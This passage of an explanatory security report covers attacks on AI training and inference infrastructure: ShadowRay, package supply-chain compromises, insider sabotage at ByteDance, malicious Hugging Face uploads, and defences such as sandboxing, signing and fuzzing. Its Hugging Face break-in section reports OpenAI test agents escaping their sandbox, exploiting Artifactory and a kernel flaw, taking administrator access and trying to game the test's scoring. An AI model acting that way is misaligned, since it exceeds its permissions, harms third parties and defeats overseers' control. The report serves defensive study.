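*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs to exposed clusters, then used Ray's own scheduling features to run their program on every machine in each cluster. They typically took only about 60% of the processing power so that the victim's work would continue and the theft would be harder to spot. They also removed other criminals' mining software and used the captured clusters to look for new victims.

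One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers stole database passwords and used some machines for denial-of-service attacks. On one server, they had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen proprietary models, but don't report that anyone changed a model's weights.

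Lumelsky and Elbaz also counted over 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The larger figure includes honeypots, which are decoys researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, so the total is not a count of victims. Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack. The job histories and the attackers' files are better evidence of the campaign than the number of exposed servers.

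The official records haven't settled the argument. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still lists the flaw but marks it "Disputed". A later CVE was about the authentication that Anyscale had added in version 2.52.0 being off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the CVE Program rejected that later CVE in December 2025, partly because the behaviour wasn't a valid vulnerability under Ray's own security model. Because of the dispute, an operator who looks for a patched version of Ray won't find one.

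Ray's documentation is inconsistent about whether authentication is now on by default. One page has instructions for opting out, but Ray's *Token Authentication* gives "disabled" as the default. The pages may describe different versions. Even with authentication on, Ray doesn't isolate jobs on a shared cluster from each other, so one researcher's stolen password could put everyone's training runs at risk.

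### Dependencies

An attacker can also get code onto a training machine by putting it in a package that the researchers install. PyTorch publishes a "nightly" build for people who want features before they reach a stable release. In December 2022, this build depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch hosted on its own site. An attacker used the dependency confusion described earlier, uploading a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's site during installation, so people who installed the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's version.

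According to PyTorch, the malicious program collected environment variables, the keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it would have missed any sizeable checkpoint, but login keys are far smaller. The program ran only when other code imported the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default, so some people who installed it may have lost nothing. Stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

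The best-documented comparable case of 2026 involved LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. It isn't a training tool, but the attack would work on any popular package. The attackers used a stolen token, a kind of password, to publish malware under LiteLLM's own name, so they didn't need a lookalike name. The malware ran on installation and stole passwords and files. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the token's theft to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner.

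PyPI blocked the malicious versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the attackers uploaded them. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 in that time, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took the newest version available. The number of victims was probably much lower than the number of downloads, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

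LiteLLM's developers then switched to short-lived publishing credentials, which are less useful to a thief, but attackers compromised the package again that October. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes malware that used Python's startup hooks to run whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM.

Attackers have also compromised training software directly. On 30 April 2026, PyTorch Lightning's developers warned that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to steal credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces their advisory, which still gave no cause when last updated on 12 May. The developers told users to go back to version 2.6.1, which did not contain the malware but still had the module-import flaw that became public in July.

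People can install such a package without having heard of it. According to VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*, the software company Intercom traced a compromise of its packages to a speech-processing library that had installed the malicious version of Lightning as a dependency.

Stolen credentials may give attackers access to a lab's training code. In May 2026, attackers offered to sell what they described as five gigabytes of source code from the French AI company Mistral, including code for training models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral confirmed a breach of a code management system but said the attackers had not compromised its research environments or main code repositories. If the attackers only copied code, they learned how Mistral trains its models, but an attacker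 who could also change the code might influence the next model.

### Insiders

An employee with access to the training code can attack it without exploiting a flaw, stealing a password or planting a malicious package. The best-known case is from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and public accounts of it mix confirmed facts with allegations and rumours.

ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with a model-training project in its advertising technology team, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. Chen also reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company denied any effect on its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

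According to Wang and Jin, ByteDance accused the intern in an internal memo of tampering with code in June and July 2024 out of anger over how the team shared its computing resources. Chinese media reported the memo in November. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case. These are one side's allegations, and the former intern didn't immediately respond to questions from Mo and Goh (2024), who covered the lawsuit for Reuters.

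Social media posts claimed that the sabotage disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated". It later sued for far less, which is consistent with that statement, though a company might ask an intern for less than it had lost. Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports another rumour, that the intern inserted the code using malware connected with Hugging Face.

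That last rumour would change what kind of attack this was. If the intern used a malicious model file to run code on colleagues' machines, it was an implementation attack, and a restricted loader might have stopped it. Patching the software would have made no difference if the intern only edited files that interns could edit, because the software was then working as intended.

### Changes that outlast a patch

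When an attacker takes over an inference server, the operator can fix the flaw, rebuild the machine and load a clean copy of the model. The operator can also recover if a malicious pickle alters the model in memory at loading time, as long as they have a clean file. After an attack on a training run, there may be no clean copy, because every later version of the model builds on the altered one.

At each training step, the program measures the model's error on some examples and calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. In the simplest method, the program then updates each weight by the rule

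*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*,

where *g* is the gradient for that weight and *η* is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a weight is 0.50, the learning rate is 0.01 and the correct gradient is 2. The new weight should be 0.48. If an intruder changes the gradient to −8, the new weight is 0.58. A patch installed the next day makes later gradients correct again, but the program applies them to a model that has already moved in the wrong direction.

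An intruder could get a similar result by changing the training data before the program reads it, or by editing a checkpoint after the program saves it and before it reloads it. Controlling one machine may be enough, because large clusters often give each group of GPUs different examples and average their gradients. In a cluster with 100 groups, an intruder who controls one can shift the average by any chosen amount by shifting that group's gradient by 100 times as much. Many training programs cap the size of the averaged gradient, so the intruder might have to spread the change over many steps.

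Further training may repair crude damage, because damage that makes the model worse on ordinary text also produces gradients that correct it. A backdoor is harder to remove. If its trigger never appears in the ordinary training data, the backdoor causes no extra errors there and the gradients do little to correct it. Because the model has learned the behaviour, it remains after the developers fix the flaw in the code that allowed the attack.

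In none of the cases above is an intruder known to have altered a model that its developer then released. The ByteDance case comes closest. The company confirmed interference with a training project, but it said its language models were unaffected and hasn't published what happened to the weights of that project's model. The malicious packages stole credentials, and the ShadowRay attackers mostly wanted computing power.

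That doesn't show that nobody has done it. The ShadowRay attackers could run any code on machines that held models and datasets, so they had the necessary access. Oligo's evidence came from job histories, running processes and the attackers' own files. A small edit to a checkpoint could easily have left no trace in any of these, and only someone with a trustworthy earlier copy could have checked for one.

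### Records that would reveal a change

To find such a change, a developer needs records from the time of the training run. Many of these records use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its new hash won't match the recorded one.

| What the intruder changes | What could reveal it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A saved checkpoint | A hash calculated when the program saves the file and stored on a separate system | Changes to the weights before the program saves them |
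| The training data | Hashes of the data files and a log of the order in which the program read them | Changes made in memory after the program has read the data |
| The training code or a package | The exact version and hash of all the software in each run | Malicious code that was already in the version the developer approved |
| The gradients | Repeating part of the run from an earlier checkpoint and comparing the results | Changes too small to tell from rounding differences |

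Logs of who submitted each job and who wrote to the storage would help with all four. Lumelsky and Elbaz could reconstruct much of the second ShadowRay campaign because Ray had kept a history of the attackers' jobs. An intruder who controls the whole cluster may be able to delete such logs, so a copy stored elsewhere is more useful. Logs are less useful against an insider, whose changes may look like normal work.

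Repeating part of a run is the most direct check, but it takes a lot of computation. Suppose a run has 500,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. Repeating one of the 500 stretches between checkpoints takes 0.2% of the computation used in the original run. If an intruder tampered with one stretch and the developer repeats ten at random, there is a 2% chance that the ten include it. The method is much more practical when another record, such as an unexplained login, shows which days to examine.

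Girnus advises organisations to find out where their models come from and sign them cryptographically. A signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. But if an intruder altered the weights during training, the developer would sign the altered model and the signature would still be valid. People who download a model usually receive only the finished weights, so they must rely on the developer to have kept and checked the other records.

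## Have attackers used these flaws outside the laboratory?

Attackers have used some of these flaws, but the evidence varies in strength. For most of the flaws described so far, researchers have only shown that an attack works on their own machines. Stronger evidence comes from attempts outside the laboratory, in which someone uploads a hostile file or sends a hostile request to a stranger's server, whether or not the attack succeeds. Confirmed harm means a victim lost data, secrets, money or computing time.

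The ShadowRay campaigns against training clusters caused confirmed harm. For model files and inference servers, most of the evidence is of attempts.

### Malicious models on public hubs

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched nearly all of Hugging Face for malicious uploads. Their tool, MalHug, extracts code from model files and dataset scripts without running it, then traces what the code would do, such as collecting passwords and sending them to another machine. It ran for more than three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

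Hugging Face listed 760,999 models on 12 July 2024. The team could scan 705,991 of them, but about 133,000 of those repositories were empty. MalHug found 91 malicious models, about one in 6,300 of the repositories that contained anything. Of the 91, 76 used pickle or related formats, and the other 15 used a feature of the Keras library that lets a model file carry code. MalHug also found nine malicious scripts among the 6,578 that came with datasets.

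The team read the code by hand and found that some of these uploads were other researchers' harmless tests. The team may also have missed some malicious uploads, because its list of dangerous functions may be incomplete. It sees an upward trend because the first half of 2024 had the largest share of malicious uploads. But Hugging Face may have removed many older ones before the scan, which would produce the same pattern.

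The security company JFrog reached a similar total in 2024. Its article *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counts about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads" (a payload is the code an attacker wants to run). But it also says that most "malicious" payloads are attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code execution is possible. JFrog's own team had uploaded one of the test models, and Zhao, Hou and colleagues illustrate MalHug's method with another model from the same account.

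A payload's behavior is often a better guide to its purpose than a scanner's label. Several of the published cases contain a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to a remote machine and lets whoever controls that machine run commands on the victim's computer.

| Upload | What its code did | Test or attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A PyTorch model named "pytorchTest" | Opened the calculator on a Mac | Test |
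| A PyTorch model named "goober2" | Opened a reverse shell | Unclear |
| Ten models from an account named "star23" | Opened reverse shells to several machines | Unclear |
| A dataset named "stan_small" | Sent details of the user's system and running programs to a remote server | Unclear |
| A dataset named "best" | Stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser | Attack |

The remote address in goober2 belonged to a South Korean research network. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many other flagged models appeared to come from the same network, which suggests that researchers made them. The star23 models carried a warning not to download them, which an attacker would have little reason to add. But the shells connected to real machines, and JFrog argues that researchers should never publish a working attack. Zhao, Hou and colleagues are more suspicious of star23. Those models'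 remote addresses were in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and the team thinks the uploader may have used proxies to hide.

To learn more, JFrog connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, and no commands arrived. JFrog also infers that users who complained about one star23 model were victims, but people can report a dangerous file without having lost anything.

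In February 2025, ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The company thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than a real attack, because the uploader had not tried to imitate a popular model. According to *nullifAI*, an entry in the record of such incidents kept by CNCF, an open-source foundation, the code was a reverse shell, and Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of hearing about them.

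A disguise is a stronger sign of hostile intent. In March 2026, someone disguised a file containing a reverse shell as Qwen2, one of Alibaba's language models, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the researcher halaali198 reports finding it three days later and says every scanner on the site had missed it.

In May, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported findings from the security company HiddenLayer about a malicious Hugging Face package named "open-oss-privacy-filter", and linked the package to the WinOS 4.0 malware and to activity on npm, a public index of JavaScript packages. This account is second-hand, and Tech Jack Solutions advises readers to check HiddenLayer's original report. But the dataset that stole Chrome passwords also points to real criminals. These cases are much stronger evidence that criminals have attempted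 attacks than that the attacks caused harm.

### The attack on LMDeploy

LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a flaw (CVE-2026-33626) in the code that loads images. When a user's message contained a link to an image, the server fetched whatever the link pointed to, even if it was on the operator's private network. An outsider could therefore use the server to reach machines that were not open to the internet.

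The security company Sysdig set up a honeypot with a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes. They tried to get the server's cloud credentials, looked for databases on the same machine and tested whether the server could contact outside addresses. They also tried a management function that required no login by default and could cut the connection between machines serving the same model.

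Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time. The attacker probably worked from the advisory, which named the faulty function and the missing check. LMDeploy was attacked even though it had only 7,798 stars on GitHub, about a tenth as many as the most popular engines.

Sysdig counts the 12 and a half hours from when the advisory reached the main database. LMDeploy's developers had published it in their own repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig excludes the earlier period because people can't easily search for advisories in individual repositories, but an attacker who followed the project could have read it immediately. Sysdig set up its honeypot only after the advisory reached the main database, so it couldn't have seen an earlier attack.

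Sysdig's evidence of exploitation is a single session against a decoy with no real users, though The Hacker News reported that the flaw had come under "active exploitation in the wild". When Sysdig published its account, CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Sysdig suggests that language models help attackers turn advisories into exploits this quickly. That is plausible, but the ten requests don't show whether this attacker used one.

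### What a count of exposed servers leaves out

Unlike a honeypot, which records attacks, an internet scan counts possible targets. Oligo found thousands of open ZMQ connections and more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers, but these are not counts of inference engines.

Even a scan that recognised each engine would overstate how many servers a particular flaw affects. Suppose it found 10,000 copies of an engine, of which 90% were real servers and the rest were honeypots like Sysdig's. If 30% of the real servers ran a vulnerable version, and 5% of those had the affected feature turned on, an attacker could use the flaw on 135 of them. The scan also couldn't show whether anyone had attacked those 135 servers, or whether they held anything worth stealing.

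A scan can also miss vulnerable servers. If a server is hidden behind a company's website, a scanner would detect only the website. The attack on LMDeploy used an ordinary chat request, so it could still work on such a server if the website passed on users' image links.

### Severity and likelihood

The LMDeploy flaw has a severity score of 7.5. CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file get past PyTorch's restricted loader, has a score of 9.3, but attackers seem much less likely to use it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. CVELogic's record of the PyTorch flaw lists a 0.43% chance as of 27 May 2026, the date of its latest listed change. The estimate was 1.22% from 23 March until then, and 1% just before that. If the chance stayed at 0.43% and each 30-day period were independent, the chance over a year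 would be about 5%.

Part of the gap comes from the assumptions behind the 9.3 score. The scorers assumed that an attack needs no action from the victim, although somebody has to load the malicious file. They also left blank the field that records whether attackers are using the flaw. CVSS 4.0 treats a blank as the worst case, which is that attacks are already happening.

The flaw is also of limited use to an attacker, who needs it only against people who run an old version of PyTorch with the restricted loader turned on. An ordinary malicious pickle works against anyone on those versions who left the loader off. By contrast, the person who attacked LMDeploy only had to send a web request.

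A low EPSS score doesn't mean an operator can ignore the flaw. A company that loads strangers' checkpoints every day on an old version of PyTorch faces a higher risk than most. An attack through a file also happens on the victim's machine, where outside observers are unlikely to notice it, so a forecast based on observed attacks may be too low.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws, so OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards. The agents escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet.

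The agents got into Hugging Face through data-loading code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. The company published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which places both flaws in the same data loader. One let a dataset read files on Hugging Face's machine, including its secrets. The other let text in the dataset's configuration run as a Jinja2 template without a sandbox, so the agents could execute code. llama-cpp-python and SGLang had also run chat templates without a sandbox.

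The disclosure of 16 July described both flaws as ways to run code. OpenAI's technical report supports the later version, in which the file-reading flaw revealed secrets but did not let the agents run commands. Neither company says the agents got in through code that loads or runs a model, so the case is good evidence about the dangers of data loaders but not about inference engines.

The agents also used Hugging Face users' credentials they had found on the public internet. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to administrator access to several clusters. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. It found no sign that they had altered public models or published packages.

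Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. It reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. In both accounts, the agents weren't looking for passwords to sell, so the case is a poor guide to what criminals would do with the same access. But it shows that a flaw in a data loader can let attackers control much of a large AI company's infrastructure.

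### The private software of leading laboratories

Nearly all the evidence on inference engines and training frameworks concerns open-source projects, because outsiders can read their code and run copies as honeypots. Leading laboratories keep much of the software behind their strongest models private, so outsiders generally can't tell whether it includes code adapted from vLLM or uses pickle for internal messages, or how well it isolates the machines that hold the weights. A laboratory that writes its own engine may avoid flaws that other projects copy from each other, but fewer people will look for the mistakes it makes itself.

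According to OpenAI's report, the agents exploited several flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog product that supplied software packages to the containers OpenAI uses for training and testing. One flaw was unsafe deserialization of Ruby packages, much like the pickle flaws in Python software. The agents also used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over one of the underlying machines. These are supporting systems, so the attacks on them don't show how secure OpenAI's inference engine or training code is.

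An attack on supporting software can still reach the machines that depend on it. The agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one of their own, so any machine that fetched the image could have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

The timeline also shows that a lack of reported intrusions is weak evidence of safety. The agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June. A monitoring alert drew staff's attention to the test the next day, but they let it continue. OpenAI took the Artifactory installation offline on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made it unavailable. The agents then found another way out, and OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, a week after it had ended. A quieter intruder might have stayed hidden for longer, and a laboratory that finds an intruder may choose not to report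 it.

### Who supplies the evidence

Many reports of attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. JFrog ends its article on malicious models by recommending its own product, Artifactory, as a safer way to download models. OpenAI's agents later found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Sysdig tells readers to turn on detection rules in its own paid software.

The companies' commercial interest doesn't make their facts wrong. JFrog admits that its decoy received no commands, ReversingLabs calls its discovery a likely test, and Sysdig says that the attacker hit a honeypot. Commercial interest probably has more effect on the headlines and on which results get published. A company that runs a honeypot for months without seeing an attack has little reason to write about it, so published reports likely overrepresent fast attacks.

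The evidence from MalHug is easier to check because Zhao, Hou and colleagues published the malicious files they found. For the Hugging Face break-in, the victim and the company responsible for the agents both say the data loader was the way in. They had different reasons to play down their own mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone.

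## Which defences work, and against which part of the problem?

An operator can remove the function an attack relies on, limit who can reach it, limit what an intruder can do afterwards, check where files came from, or find the bugs before an attacker does. These defences fail in different ways, so an operator who accepts both models and requests from strangers needs several.

### Removing the dangerous function

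One defence is to remove the features that let input data call functions, so an attacker can't use them. Safetensors does this for weights files, and JSON or ordinary MessagePack does it for messages between machines. For tool arguments, a parser can replace `eval()` with Python's `ast.literal_eval`, which converts text into a value such as a list or number without running it as code. These measures don't depend on recognising an attack, so disguising one doesn't help. A restricted loader is a weaker version of the same defence because it still calls approved functions.

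A company that refuses to run publishers' code loses features, because it can't use models that need that code until someone builds the same design into its engine. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found around 45,000 repositories across five model-sharing platforms that run arbitrary code while a model loads.

A simpler format still needs code to read it, and that code can have ordinary bugs, as llama.cpp's GGUF reader did. Removing function calls from the format does not prevent a backdoor in the weights or instructions hidden in a chat template.

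### Limiting who can reach it

A firewall or login check stops most people from reaching a flaw but doesn't fix it. This is often the quickest defence to set up, and it also works against flaws nobody has found yet.

For a vLLM server, the most useful step is probably a reverse proxy that passes on only ordinary chat requests. According to vLLM's guidance, a server in development mode has an address through which anyone can call internal engine functions without an API key. The proxy blocks that address even if someone leaves development mode on by mistake. It can also limit how often each customer sends requests and how much they can ask for in each one. By default, a customer can ask vLLM for up to 16,384 answers in one request, and the guidance suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public servers.

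The proxy is another program to maintain, and it receives requests directly from strangers. The proxies that vLLM's developers suggest include nginx, which is written in C. Anthropic's public record of flaws found using its Claude models includes a memory-corruption flaw in one of nginx's optional modules. An operator who doesn't use that module isn't exposed to it, but the proxy still needs updates.

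Access limits don't stop a customer who logs in and then sends a hostile file, or an intruder who is already inside the private network.

### Limiting the damage

An attacker who can run code inside a program gets that program's permissions. The flaw in NVIDIA's Merlin gave an attacker full administrative access if the program ran as root, but would have given much less under an ordinary account with no stored keys. Girnus recommends loading checkpoints in an isolated environment for this reason.

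Operators usually isolate a program with a container or a virtual machine. A container gives the program its own view of the files and network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel can let the program escape, which is how OpenAI's agents took over one of the machines that ran their containers. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. But a virtual machine needs more memory, and operators have to update another operating system and do extra work to give the virtual machine a GPU.

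Neither containers nor virtual machines protect the host perfectly. Anthropic's record includes a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, that could let a malicious container image write to the host's files. It also includes a flaw in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, that could corrupt memory on the host.

Blocking outbound connections makes it harder to steal weights, send out conversations or download more malware. But vLLM needs some outbound connections to fetch the images and video that customers link to. A customer's link can also point to the operator's private network, and OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* explains that this traffic is hard to filter because the software managing the servers can't easily distinguish vLLM's own requests from those a customer provoked.

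vLLM's developers added a setting that restricts downloads to a list of approved sites, and another that stops an approved site from redirecting the engine elsewhere. The list protects the private network better than it protects the media decoder. The example in vLLM's guidance approves Wikimedia's upload server and GitHub, and members of the public can put files on both.

Isolation also gives a defender a place to watch what a model does. ModelShield, a tool presented in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), records the calls a program makes to the operating system and links each one to the model operation that caused it. It supports 17 frameworks and 36 file formats. It reports a model only if the model does something harmful, so a suspicious function name alone doesn't trigger a report.

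ModelShield can only detect harmful actions that happen while it is monitoring. On a test machine with no secrets, those actions do little damage, but malicious code can avoid acting if it detects the test. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* reports that most of the malicious code it found fell into a category that includes checks for virtual machines. On a live server, the alarm may come after the first file has been stolen.

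### Chromium's rule of two

In Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, Google's browser developers give a simple test for deciding when code needs isolation. A piece of code may have at most two of these three properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input.
- It uses a language without memory safety, such as C or C++.
- It runs with high privilege.

Input counts as untrustworthy if its format is complicated or it comes from a source the program can't verify. "High privilege" includes any process that runs under a user's own account, because it can do anything that user can do. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019.

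| Code | Untrustworthy input? | Unsafe language? | High privilege? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's GGUF reader, started from the owner's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same reader in a sandbox | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| vLLM's Python parser for Qwen3-Coder tool calls | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The GGUF reader could also comply with the rule without a sandbox. llama.cpp's developers could rewrite it in Rust, which checks memory use, or users could accept only files cryptographically signed by a trusted organisation. The second option is harder for the many GGUF files that volunteers convert.

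Chromium's developers allow a program to convert complicated input to a simpler format inside a sandbox and pass only the result to privileged code. A company can do the same with a pickle checkpoint by converting it to safetensors on an isolated machine and letting its servers read only the new file. Any malicious code in the checkpoint then runs on a machine where there is nothing to steal. An attacker who takes over the converter could still write false weights into the new file.

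The Python parser passes the test even though it ran attackers' code, because Chromium's developers wrote the rule mainly to prevent memory corruption. As of March 2019, memory corruption was the obvious cause of all but about 5 of 130 public critical bugs in their browser. In Python inference software, many of the worst flaws come from `eval()` and pickle instead. A version of the rule for such software could treat any code that can run its input as if it were written in an unsafe language.

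Python code doesn't always count as memory-safe. Chromium's developers don't count code as memory-safe if it merely wraps unsafe code in a safe language, such as an Android image decoder with a Java interface and C++ inside. By that standard, vLLM's video loading isn't memory-safe, because its Python code passes the file to OpenCV and FFmpeg, which are written mainly in C++ and C.

Security tools can break the rule too. Hugging Face's scanners include ClamAV, an antivirus program that examines untrusted files and relies heavily on C. Anthropic's record lists three high-severity flaws in ClamAV's code for unpacking files. A company that scans downloaded models should therefore put the scanner in a sandbox as well.

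### Establishing where a file came from

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets a developer sign files without guarding a secret key for years. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the developer logs in to an ordinary account. The signing program creates a temporary pair of keys in memory and gets a short-lived certificate that ties them to that account. It then signs the file and records the signature in a public log, which shows that the certificate was valid when the file was signed.

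Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of a tool for signing models. The person checking a model has to name the account they expect to have signed it, because an attacker can also sign a malicious model, and that signature will be valid for the attacker's account.

IBM signs some of its Granite models this way. Users who follow its instructions check everything in the repository, including the configuration and chat template, except two items that Git, the version-control system, uses for its own records. If IBM had signed only the weights, an attacker could have changed `config.json` without invalidating the signature.

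A user can check a downloaded model's signature with one command, so the main difficulty is getting publishers to sign. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the project, points out that the team that trains a model usually isn't the team that deploys it. Signatures stop matching when someone quantizes or converts a model, because the files change. Whoever made the new copy has to sign it, and users have to decide whether to trust that signer.

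A valid signature from the right account doesn't show that the file is harmless. An attacker who steals the developer's account can make valid signatures, much as the LiteLLM attackers used a stolen token to publish malware under the package's own name. Google (2023) acknowledged that signatures have limits and proposed adding a signed record of how the model was made. OpenSSF plans to include details such as the sources of the training data.

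A company can pin each software dependency, which means installing only an exact version whose hash matches a recorded one. A company that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious release automatically. But pinning also delays security fixes until someone updates the pinned version.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a newer method for the running server, which proves cryptographically that a particular model produced a response. The provider first commits to the model, and each later proof ties a response to that commitment. An intruder who altered the weights in memory or replaced the answers could not produce valid proofs, but the proofs would not be affected if the intruder only copied the weights or read customers' conversations.

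### Finding the bugs first

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software. Google (2023) said the service covered more than 1,000 projects for free and had led to fixes for over 10,000 vulnerabilities. llama.cpp is one of the projects it covers.

Fuzzing tests only the code it reaches. *Fuzz introspector* (2026), an automatic report from April, shows that one of llama.cpp's fuzzers had run 14.39% of the functions it could in principle reach. That fuzzer tests the grammar code, which restricts a model's output to a set format. *Fuzz introspector* (2025) reports that a different fuzzer can reach the GGUF reader. Even so, in May 2026 an individual researcher reported several more flaws in llama.cpp's C++ and Python code for reading GGUF files (oss-security, *Security Advisory*, 2026).

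A fuzzer also needs a sign that something has gone wrong, usually a crash. When Transformers ignored `trust_remote_code`, it loaded the model and ran the publisher's code without any error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, in which the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. GRIEF, the fuzzer from Zhao and colleagues, looks for slowdowns and changed answers as well as crashes, so it can find bugs that don't cause a crash.

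AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and judged 94% to be real. Some reports to maintainers had skipped that review, and a firm could count a bug as real even if the maintainer would never fix it, but the gap between reports and known patches is still large. Anthropic calls the difficulty of fixing flaws, compared with finding them, "a major challenge for cybersecurity", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

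None of the published entries in Anthropic's record concerns an inference engine. This is weak evidence about whether anyone has searched the engines, because Anthropic names a project only after the private disclosure period ends, and most entries are still secret.

### Rewriting the code in a safer language

Developers may never finish finding memory errors one at a time, so some replace the code that allows them. Chromium's developers describe a range of options from safer C++ libraries to Rust, which helps more but takes more effort.

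AI has reduced the work of translating C code into Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google's security team used AI to replace giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, with a Rust version. The team checked the new version with differential fuzzing, in which a tool gives both versions the same altered inputs and compares their results. The Rust version ran as fast as the original, but the AI's translation still needed human oversight.

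vLLM also has an optional Rust replacement for the Python code that receives requests, described in *Rust Frontend (experimental)*. Its design, described in *vllm-frontend-rs*, includes the web server, the chat-template code, the tool-call parsers and the tokenizer. Version 0.26.0 added support for video and audio, according to vLLM's release notes. The engine behind it still runs in Python.

Rewriting a Python front end in Rust improves memory safety less than it seems to, because Python is already memory-safe. The larger benefit may be that Rust has no built-in equivalent of `eval()` or pickle, so a developer is less likely to run a customer's text as code by accident. A Rust front end that passes video to a C decoder would still be exposed to that decoder's flaws.

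The code most prone to memory corruption has changed less. llama.cpp, which reached version 1.0.0 on 13 November 2026 (ggml-org, *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, 2026), is still mainly a C++ project. rvLLM, a small from-scratch rewrite of vLLM in Rust, still uses 15 separate GPU programs, which Rust's ordinary memory checks don't cover.

Some developers are instead moving to C and C++. *Why we write our own C and C++ engines* (Di Giacinto, 2026) describes a C++ version of vLLM that takes up 66 megabytes, compared with 9.1 gigabytes for a normal installation. It matched or slightly exceeded vLLM's speed and produced identical output in the test. A smaller installation has fewer dependencies for an attacker to compromise, and without Python there is no pickle. But a bug in any of its file readers or request parsers can now corrupt memory.

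### Machine-checked proofs

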